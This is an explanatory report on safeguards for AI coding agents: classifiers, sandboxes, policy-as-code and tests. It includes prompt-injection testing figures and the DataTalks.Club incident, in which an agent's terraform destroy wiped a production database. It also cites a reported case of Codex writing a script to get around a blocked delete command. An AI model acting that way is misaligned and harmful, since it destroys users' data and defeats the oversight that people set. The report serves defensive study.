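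The drawback is that the classifier often cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic accepted this after testing two alternatives. Adding explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

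OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex, whose reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool outputs but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can therefore see where a job's name came from, but it is also more open to influence from the agent's account of events.

Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test both products against the same attacks, but the results cannot show which design is better. Anthropic reports that the firm tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on recent Claude models with no reviewer succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review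 after the test.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and told to find a safer path without trying to evade the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes. This requires someone to be present. In March, unattended runs ended when they reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

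### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the classifier on employees' real tool calls, on real overeager actions and on synthetic attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

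The second stage can release an action that the first stage flagged, but it cannot stop one that the first stage cleared. It can therefore only reduce false positives and increase misses. In the real traffic, it cut blocks from about 850 to 40. It released roughly 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous and the measured rates hold. The first stage alone would stop about 9 of them, along with 849 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop about 8, along with 40 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would therefore let through about one more dangerous action but avoid about 800 needless blocks. About one block in six would be justified with both stages, compared with one in ninety with the first alone.

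The 17% corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 8% to 30%. The 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated runs, though Anthropic does not explain it. The rise from 6.6% to 17% amounts to only five or six actions.

The 52 overeager actions are also not a random sample, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterward. Actions that went unnoticed are missing, and those may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

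Miss rates were lower in later tests, but those tests used planted dangers. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used one set of these attacks to improve the classifier. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate in real traffic, so the 17% figure is still more relevant to ordinary overeagerness, despite its small sample.

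Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Unrequested harm on the scale of deleting production data appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so auto mode's figure would fall without any gain in safety if the safety systems flagged trivial matters more readily in that mode. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve manually may be doing riskier work.

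The software company Gusto found that the classifier denied at least one action in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective, but false alarms alone could account for the figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per reviewed action, a session with 26 such actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

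In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (a command that overwrites a project's shared history), but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to overwrite anything, and approving one action does not cover a similar one later in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

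The problem is hard because a usable reviewer has to consider consent. The same force-push may be a disaster in one session and exactly what the user ordered in another, and a reviewer that ignored consent would have to block both or allow both. Users may not understand every command, but they usually know what they meant to ask for, which is an advantage no classifier has. A short question such as "Did you want to overwrite the shared history?" would use that knowledge better than a prompt showing the raw command.

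When an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, its instructions take the place of the user's message, so everything in them appears to have the user's approval. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier on the instructions before the second agent starts, while it can still identify them as coming from the first agent rather than the user. It also reviews the second agent's work before returning the results to the first agent.

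Anthropic has since made consent harder to infer. According to the current documentation, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is no longer enough. An approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval.

Anthropic divides its written rules for the classifier into soft denials, which a user's clear consent can override, and hard denials, which apply regardless of consent. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is a hard denial by default, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier doesn't have to judge whether the user consented to a hard-denied action, but it still has to recognise that the action falls under the rule.

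### The case for a deterministic sandbox

Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published the day auto mode launched, that any AI-based protection against prompt injection is inherently non-deterministic. He would rather run his agents in a sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections by fixed rules. Engineers can inspect these rules and know what they forbid. A catch rate only describes how a model did on a set of tests, and an attacker can try something the tests did not include.

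Repeated attempts increase the difference between the classifier and the sandbox. If every attempt to steal data had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 16% in three attempts and 69% in twenty. Real attempts are not independent, and the limit on repeated blocks reduces their number. Still, unless the sandbox has a flaw, it stops a blocked network connection every time.

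Willison also points out that auto mode's default rules let the agent install packages that the project already lists. If the list does not fix exact versions, the agent could install a malicious release of a compromised package. An attack of this kind had hit the LiteLLM package the morning he wrote. The defaults still allow these installations. A sandbox that permits downloads from the usual package site would also have let the bad release in, but it could have limited which files the package read and where it sent them.

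The developers mainly reply that people will not keep a strict sandbox switched on. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because each new capability must be configured and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file gave permanent permission to start Codex in its unguarded "yolo" mode. Without an automatic reviewer, even a fallible one, such users would realistically have no check at all.

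A sandbox also cannot distinguish between two uses of the same permission. For example, uploading code to a company's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one may leak it. An automatic reviewer can consider the destination and the user's request. Trębacz and colleagues accept that Auto-review gives up determinism to gain this flexibility.

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear which actions are at issue. In OpenAI's snapshot, fixed limits already governed 9,280 of the 10,000 actions. A sandbox without exceptions would refuse the other 720, including the 713 that the reviewer approved. Manual approval would send 720 prompts to a person who may have stopped reading them. Having a model review the actions that the sandbox would otherwise block is a reasonable compromise.

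Willison's objection is strongest when auto mode runs without a sandbox, because nothing then limits the damage from a harmful command that auto mode misses. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands that works with auto mode, but auto mode does not require it. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), recommends using auto mode in isolated environments. Codex has a similar but smaller weakness, because any request that its reviewer wrongly approves runs outside the sandbox.

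Fixed limits also have gaps. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent inside the Codex sandbox could tamper with an installed package that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox. The agent also has broad read access, which may expose passwords and keys elsewhere on the machine. Rules that match the text of a command can miss the same command written differently, and Anthropic advises users who need a firm check to add a program that inspects the whole command.

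### Changes since August 2026

Both products have since added fixed limits around the model's judgement. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, reports that the Codex release of 7 August blocks the use of credentials in code repositories that the user has not marked as trusted. The release also adds a command-line option, `--approve-for-me`, that turns on Auto-review. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that from version 0.150.0 the sandbox denies access to a file when it cannot work out which rule applies. Some of those requests previously went through on Linux.

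Claude Code now combines the sandbox and the classifier to control network access. A sandboxed command starts with no connection, and the agent has to list the hosts the command needs. The classifier reviews the command and the list together, and if it approves, only that command can connect to those hosts. Anthropic also runs some reviews on its own servers, and Claude Code denies an action if the server examines it but returns no verdict.

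Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The harness supplies this information, so the agent cannot add its own interpretation.

In March, the default rules blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, because this bypasses pull-request review. The current defaults allow it, although the classifier still checks the content for problems such as leaked secrets. They still block merging a pull request that no human has approved. A team that relies on human review before code reaches the main branch therefore needs protection on the repository or a rule that makes Claude Code ask before each push.

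More people now depend on these defaults because auto mode has become the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every Claude Code plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Claude Code's classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6, so the error rates from March were measured on an older model under older rules.

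### What people still check themselves

Neither developer claims that its reviewer makes an agent safe. OpenAI's testers were sometimes able to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system ever to offer deterministic guarantees. They also warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could disguise a harmful request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning.

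Anthropic advises against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It repeated this advice in an August post that also reported auto mode far outperforming paid testers. The advice is consistent with that result, because a classifier that outperforms people who click through prompts can still do worse than an engineer who knows the production system and reads each command.

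Some users already divide their work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that Anthropic chose as success stories. Their satisfaction is therefore unsurprising, but the exceptions they make are informative. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all of his own coding, but when Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he checks the review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

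Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which leaves people more time for the decisions they still make themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for investigations and log audits. He switches it off for changes to production infrastructure and checks every tool call himself, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be.

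## Previewing infrastructure changes and checking them against written rules

Many organisations define their cloud infrastructure in text files that list the servers, databases, networks and access rights they want. A tool then creates or changes the real resources to match. The tool works out the necessary changes before making them, so it can first show a person a list of those changes, which is a much better basis for a decision than a raw command. The list has a fixed structure, so a program can also check it against written rules. Unlike the model-based reviewers in Codex and Claude Code, this program always gives the same answer to the same input.

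### From an edited file to an applied plan

Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, is a widely used tool of this kind. It keeps a state file, which records the real resources it manages and links each one to its entry in the configuration. A careful team puts an agent's change through five steps:

1. The agent edits the configuration.
2. `terraform plan` looks up the current settings of the resources in the state file, compares them with the configuration, and lists what Terraform would create, change, destroy or replace. The team's automation saves this plan to a file.
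3. A policy engine evaluates the plan against policy-as-code.
4. A person reads whatever the rules have not settled.
5. `terraform apply` carries out the saved plan.

Applying the saved file matters because `terraform apply` without it makes a new plan, which may differ from the one the person read.

Two common policy engines are Open Policy Agent, a free general-purpose engine with its own rule language, Rego, and Sentinel, which HashiCorp built for its own products. A Sentinel rule can be advisory, so that a violation only produces a warning, or it can stop the run, with or without the option for an authorised person to override it.

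### A plan that replaces one database

Suppose a team asks an agent to prepare its systems for a security audit, and the agent's Terraform plan covers 40 resources. Terraform would create 31, change 8 in place and replace 1, the production database. The agent has turned on storage encryption, which Amazon's database service cannot add to an existing database, so Terraform would delete the database and create an encrypted, empty one.

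The plan shows this, but not prominently. Terraform counts a replacement as both an addition and a deletion, so the summary reads 32 to add, 8 to change and 1 to destroy. A hurried reviewer who knows the task was to turn on encryption could easily approve the plan.

In plain words, a rule to catch the problem might be: "If a plan would delete a production database, even to replace it, a person must approve the deletion." In Rego, it takes a few lines:

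```rego
package terraform

needs_approval contains rc.address if {
  some rc in input.resource_changes
  rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
  rc.change.before.tags.env == "production"
  "delete" in rc.change.actions
}
```

The rule finds any Amazon database instance in the plan that has a production tag and a deletion among its planned actions. Terraform records a replacement as a deletion plus a creation, so the rule also catches replacements, which a rule that looked only for plain deletions would miss.

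Open Policy Agent returns the names of the matching resources. The team's automation can then reject the plan and send it back to the agent, or pause and refer it to a database administrator. The administrator can ask a specific question, such as whether anyone has already copied the data into an encrypted database.

This rule is a blocking check, so a reviewer still needs to look at the other 39 changes. A plan is normally applied as a whole, so the one flagged database also delays them until the agent removes the encryption change and makes a new plan.

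To reduce the number of plans people have to read, the team also needs rules that approve plans automatically, such as one that approves any plan that only adds resources from an approved list. These rules have to check each resource's settings as well as its type, because a plan that only adds a storage bucket could still let anyone on the internet read it. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether model-written Terraform was valid and worked, not whether it was secure. It cites industry analyses that attribute nearly 23% of cloud security incidents to misconfigured resources.

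### What a plan cannot show

Some values do not exist until Terraform applies the plan. If an access policy mentions a resource that the same plan will create, its whole text may appear only as "known after apply". A Rego rule that searches the text for excessive permissions then finds nothing to match and doesn't flag the plan. The same happens in the database example if someone forgot the production tag. A safer rule would require approval for any database deletion unless a tag marks the database as disposable, so that a missing tag triggers a review.

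A plan can also miss changes that people make outside Terraform. Terraform detects manual changes to resources recorded in its state file, but it does not look for resources missing from that file. It also will not apply a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made, but this check misses manual changes made in the cloud provider's console, because they do not alter the state file.

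Rejecting every outdated plan also blocks operations that are still safe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on a PostgreSQL database in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They scripted 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as promoting a data snapshot or deleting a file, and changed the data while each operation was pending, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that made the operation unsafe. When the change was harmless, a guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked 100% of operations, and one that reacted to a new version of the relevant record blocked 80%. A guard that rechecked the safety conditions at the moment of the write blocked none.

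All three guards stopped every unsafe operation that the written conditions covered, but the guard that rechecked those conditions missed all five other hazards missing from them. Terraform's check on saved plans resembles the stricter guards, since any new version of the state file invalidates the plan. This strictness makes sense for rare and dangerous changes, but someone must review each new plan, and a person who has just approved a nearly identical one may not read it closely.

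Zheng and colleagues also found that when the data changed between an ordinary advance check and an unconditional write, 45.5% of the scripted writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check.

A plan also describes the database but not the data in it, so the entry for deleting an empty test database looks much the same as the entry for deleting one with years of customer records. The plan also cannot show whether anyone wants the change. In the example, the team asked for the encryption but not the loss of data, and someone who knows both the task and the system has to notice the difference.

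### Rules on individual tool calls

A plan check covers only changes that go through the plan. An agent with a command line and the right credentials can delete a database without using Terraform, so another approach is to check every tool call the agent makes.

Amazon released Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore for general use in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts traffic between the agent and its tools and checks each request against written rules before allowing access. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules.

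According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway checks who is making the request, which tool the agent is calling and the values the agent has supplied. It refuses the call unless a "permit" rule matches, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any permit. The order of the rules makes no difference.

In one of AWS's examples, a permit rule allows refunds under $500 and a forbid rule blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order. A $300 refund on a 30-day-old order goes through. The same refund on a 120-day-old order fails because the forbid rule matches, and an $800 refund fails because no rule permits it. The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always block, so the agent does not try to use it.

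The decision is reliable only if the values in the request are correct. In the refund example, the agent supplies the order date, so if it gives a wrong but recent date, the 90-day rule does not apply. AWS's examples take other facts, such as a customer's membership tier, from a signed login token that the model cannot alter. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier calls, so ten refunds of $499 would each pass unless another system tracked the total.

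AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends using Cedar rules to enforce the usual three risk tiers (act alone, notify a person, or wait for approval). Cedar can only allow or deny an action, so a separate workflow has to pause the agent and contact the approver.

### Rules for a domain and rules for a task

The research systems *AgentSpec* and *Progent* test how well such rules work. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with three main parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and a response. For example, a money transfer can trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user for approval. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or have the model reconsider.

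The researchers wrote 25 rules for a coding agent and gave it 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them (about 17%) harmless. Every instruction was meant to be risky, so the test doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

One test gave a simulated household robot both hazardous and safe tasks. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With rules, it completed none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules took only a few milliseconds.

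Rules for a whole domain have to allow everything any legitimate task might need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a new set of rules for each task. If the user asks for a summary of unread emails, the rules allow reading email but not sending it. A prompt injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger then fails, because no rule permits sending.

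But an agent often discovers what permissions it needs during the task. An email may contain a to-do list that requires posting to Slack. The model can therefore propose new rules as it works, but a hostile email could influence those too. Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules allow anything the old ones did not. An update that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, while one that adds any needs approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had criticised an earlier version of Progent because hostile text could lead it to relax its own restrictions.

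Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. These results come from a deliberately pessimistic setting that automatically approved every request for new permissions. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion.

Only 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo added permissions, so a person would make far fewer decisions than if they had to approve every action. As a clearing check, the solver offers an unusually strong guarantee because it never clears an update that grants a new permission. However, it does not guarantee that the initial rules were right, and it cannot stop an attack that uses only permissions the task needs. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that users may approve new permissions they should refuse.

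### Who writes the rules and how they go wrong

Rules for infrastructure usually come from a platform or security team, which writes them once for many projects. The team has to keep them where the agent cannot edit them, or the agent could remove a rule that blocks it. In AgentCore, an administrator writes the rule in Cedar or describes it in ordinary language for a model to translate. In Progent, an organisation can set permanent rules that the model's rules for a particular task cannot override.

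Deterministic rules can still be wrong, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out about its own rule engine. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, for example, the stated requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the sample code requires an amount under 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. This mistake is harmless, but a reader could just as easily miss a dangerous one.

When rules drafted by a language model fail, they tend to be either too narrow or too strict. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to write AgentSpec rules from examples. The rules caught 87.26% of risky code. They missed some of the rest because the model had listed only the sensitive files in its examples, leaving similar files unprotected. Other rules were too strict. When asked to prevent a household robot from pouring unsafely, the model banned it from pouring anything, even water onto a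 houseplant.

The robot results are harder to interpret because the paper describes its 95.56% figure in two ways. In one place, the figure is the share of risky cases caught, and in another it is precision, the share of flagged cases that were truly risky. The paper also reports a recall of 70.96%, and recall normally means the share of risky cases caught. The miss rate could therefore be about 4% or about 29%.

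*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules, then checks each rule against the list of available tools. Of the 79 rules drafted for an airline's customer-service agent, 29 (37%) were structurally defective, meaning they could not work as written. For a retailer, the figure was 7 of 53 (13%). One retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the lookup tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

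The repaired airline rules cut policy violations from 66.3% of the agent's data-changing calls to 2.6%, and the repaired retail rules cut them from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent made about a third as many of these calls, but its success on tasks improved. Yu and colleagues cite a similar result from *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), in which four hand-written checks raised an airline agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Blocking a forbidden change can help an agent finish its task, because the change might have corrupted records the agent needs.

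Structural checks cannot detect a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule against records of earlier conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. Any team with logs of past work can run this test before a rule takes effect. The test mainly reveals rules that are too strict, because the disasters that a rule might miss are rare in ordinary logs.

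Fixing a gap can also make a rule too strict. In a test with a Slack agent, attacks got through in 15 of 105 cases because one rule checked for a value that the tool did not use. Replacing it with a broader rule stopped all the attacks but cut the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

Yu and colleagues also compared their system, NOMOS, with Progent on 16 banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time with Progent and never with NOMOS, while ordinary tasks succeeded 62.5% of the time with Progent and 70.8% with NOMOS. The difference on ordinary tasks is too small to be conclusive with so few tasks, and the researchers ran the comparison themselves. Most of the attacks that Progent missed involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which do not name the recipient, so the model could not write a rule to restrict the payment. NOMOS stopped these attacks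 with a fixed rule against paying unfamiliar accounts, but that rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill.

Formal analysis can catch more mistakes before a rule takes effect. AgentCore checks that drafted rules refer to real tools and values, then uses mathematical proofs to find rules that can never apply, rules that allow everything and rules that cancel each other out. It can also show whether an edit makes the rules more permissive, which is hard to tell from reading them when the edit adds a condition to an exception. AWS says this process significantly improves the accuracy of drafted rules but gives no figure. The analysis would not find the $500 error, because "under 500" is a consistent rule.

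*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tries to settle what the requirements mean first. It breaks them into small statements, has a person or another model approve each one, and then checks the finished rules against the approved statements. The rules matched an independent reference in 89.0% of 200 test cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote them directly.

One of their examples shows why someone has to review the small statements. "Band members may download any track" could mean that members of any band may download an album, or that only members of the band that made it may. If the reviewer approves the wrong reading, every later check will confirm that the rules implement it correctly. Language models are useful for drafting rules but not reliable enough to put them into force without review. Reviewing a rule once is less tiring than reviewing every action it governs.

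### How an agent deleted the DataTalks.Club database

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, a free online school for data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, gave his own account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), and Fortune (2026) also reported the incident. He added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

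Grigorev was setting up a second website. Claude Code advised him to keep its infrastructure separate, but he added it to the school's Terraform project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had left the state file on his old laptop, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems, and its plan listed about a hundred resources to create instead of the five or six he expected. He noticed, but Claude Code was running with permission checks turned off and had already started applying the plan, which he stopped partway.

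Grigorev then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates it had just created. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from his old laptop, and the agent unpacked the production state file into the current project without his noticing. The agent then suggested that `terraform destroy` would be simpler than deleting the resources one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command deleted the network, the servers, the automated backups and the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Amazon found a hidden copy of the backup and restored it about 24 hours later.

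A mandatory pause after the first plan would have prevented the duplicates, because Grigorev recognised the problem as soon as he saw the number of new resources. A rule requiring approval for unusually large plans would also have helped at that point, but the database rule from the earlier example would not have, because the plan contained no deletions.

Asking Grigorev to approve the `terraform destroy` command would probably not have saved the database, because he had already seen the agent propose it and agreed. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it, but he didn't know that the state file had changed, and the command didn't show this. A list of the resources to be deleted would have included the production database by name. Terraform normally shows such a list and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline describes the command as "auto-approve", an option that skips the confirmation.

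A saved plan would have given further protection. If Grigorev had approved a saved plan to delete the duplicates, Terraform would have refused to apply it after the production state file replaced the one used to create the plan.

The database rule would have caught the final deletion only if the database had been tagged as production and the agent had gone through the policy engine. Terraform does not call Open Policy Agent when someone runs `terraform destroy` on a laptop, so the rule is effective only if the automated pipeline holds the production credentials and the agent does not.

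A rule blocking `terraform destroy` as a tool call would have stopped that command too. But the agent had already been deleting resources with Amazon's command-line tool, so it had another way to reach the database. Grigorev told Rootly about a post he had seen in which Codex, blocked from running a delete command, wrote a Python script that did the same thing. He concluded that restricting what an agent can reach is safer than trying to block every dangerous command.

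Deletion protection on the database would have blocked the deletion whichever tool the agent used, unless the agent had first switched the protection off. Grigorev now uses safeguards that don't depend on his noticing a mistake in time. He has since turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS and moved the state file to shared storage. He also keeps backups outside Terraform and restores one every night to check that it works.

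He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. An agent can prepare a plan, but he reads it and runs the commands himself. He considered Atlantis, a tool that runs Terraform through pull requests, but decided it was excessive for a one-person project in which he would be approving his own changes. He admits he is probably still overconfident about Terraform, so the deletion protection and separate backups may be more dependable than his reading of the plans.

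## Tests and type checkers before code review

Terraform can list what a change will do to a company's servers before anyone applies it. No tool can list everything that ordinary program code will do, because that depends on the data the code receives. Programmers instead run checks that can block a change before a colleague reads it, and many teams did this long before agents wrote any code.

### What a pass establishes

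Suppose a support team reports that the order export times out for the largest customers, and an agent submits this fix in Java:

```java
List<Order> exportOrders(Account account) {
    return orders.find(account, 1000);
}
```

The number passed to `find` limits the export to 1,000 orders. The code compiles, so it follows the grammar of the language, and every function and variable it mentions exists. The types also match, because `find` accepts an account and a whole number and returns a list of orders. Java's compiler checks types itself, while Python programmers use a separate type checker. Type checking covers every run of the program, but it checks only the kind of each value, so it accepts 1,000,000 as well as 1,000.

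Static analysis also examines code without running it. It looks for patterns that often cause trouble, such as a file that the program never closes or user input that goes straight into a database query. A clean report means only that the analyser found none of the patterns it checks for. This function contains none of them, so its report would be clean.

The test suite has two tests of the export. One exports an account with 20 orders and checks that all 20 are included, and the other checks that the largest account exports within ten seconds. Both pass.

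The fix is still wrong. The agent removed the time-out, but a customer with 40,000 orders now receives a file with only 1,000 of them and no warning that the rest are missing. A test that counted the orders in the largest export would have caught this, but its author would have had to realise that an export could be fast and incomplete. A reviewer who knows that customers use the file for their tax returns would probably object at once.

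### From the model to the code owner at Google

Google has used these checks on many model-written changes. Some of its systems identify items by 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. When a system is running out of numbers, developers must move it to 64-bit integers and update all the code that handles the ID. They once spent about two years doing this by hand for a single ID.

Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe a system that automates much of the work. Every night it searches Google's shared codebase for references to the ID, follows references to those references up to five steps away, and sets aside those that clearly need no change. A version of Google's Gemini model receives each remaining file with the suspect line numbers and a short instruction in English. The system then applies six checks, starting with the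 cheapest:

1. The model returned a complete answer.
2. It changed more than the spacing.
3. The new file can be parsed, and its structure differs from the old one.
4. The model, shown the file before and after, agrees that the change was necessary.
5. The code builds.
6. The regression tests, which check that existing features still work, pass.

If a file fails any check, the system discards the model's version and leaves the file to a developer. The finished files are grouped into code changes. One of three developers inspects each change, makes any final corrections and sends it to the team that owns that code, which decides whether to accept it.

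Over twelve months, the three developers migrated 39 IDs through 595 changes.

| Who wrote the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 214 | 36% |
| Model, then edited by a developer | 229 | 38% |
| Developer alone | 152 | 26% |

The model therefore wrote at least the first version of 74% of the changes. Measured by characters edited, its share was 69%. But developers edited more than half of the changes the model had started, so passing the checks often did not make a change ready to submit. Ziftci and colleagues do not report how many of those edits corrected errors, or how many faults each check stopped.

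In interviews, the developers estimated that the system halved the total time spent on a migration compared with their earlier manual attempts, but nobody had tracked the hours. They had also given feedback while the system was being built, which may have made their estimate generous. Some of the saving probably came from a better search for references, since the earlier method relied on matching text patterns. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, a companion Google report by Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), also describes significant time savings but makes no comparison with other approaches.

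Splitting the final reviews among code owners kept them manageable. The 595 changes went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams, or about two per reviewer in a year if each change had one reviewer. Reviewers with so few changes have little chance to tire, and they know the code. By contrast, one of the three developers handled 290 changes and another handled 251.

The developers also valued the automatic validation because they previously had to start the checks by hand and wait for the results before deciding whether a change was ready for the code's owners to review. False alarms reduced the time saved. If a test was already failing for an unrelated reason, the system held back a sound change until a developer persuaded the owners to fix the test.

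The paper uses an invented toy shop to show a fault that the build check misses. One line of the shop's code reads the first bit of a toy's ID, at position 31. In a 64-bit ID the first bit is at position 63, but the old line still compiles because the function it calls already accepts 64-bit numbers. Tests that use only small IDs may miss the fault too, so Google instructs the model to put IDs above ten billion into the tests. This is sensible, but the model then edits both the code and the tests that check it, so the developer has to inspect both.

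### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Google's figures do not show how many changes would have been acceptable without edits. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, came closer to measuring this using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that scores solutions with tests. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and said whether they would merge each one or request changes. The main analysis covered five models and 95 issues, and treated only pull requests that had passed the tests as candidates for merging.

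The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without being told which patches these were. They accepted only 68%, although they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average. The rejections show how much a merge decision depends on who reviews the patch and when, not that a third of the projects' code is bad.

The maintainers would have merged between about a third and a half of the agents' pull requests that passed the tests. METR divides these rates by 68%, the rate for human-written patches, to allow for the reviewers' inconsistency, and concludes that roughly half of the passing pull requests would not be merged. This adjustment is uncertain because the human rate is based on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

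Although passing the tests was a poor reason to merge a change in this setting, failing them was a good reason to send it back. Of roughly 465 usable attempts by the five models, 265 passed, so the tests removed about two-fifths of the attempts before a maintainer saw them. The tests also rejected few good changes. In a small side check, METR found a valid patch among the failures for only 1 of 27 issues.

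METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches did not resolve the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only the last kind of problem is plainly one that tests aren't meant to catch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many outright test failures gave way to patches whose only problem was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved that quality.

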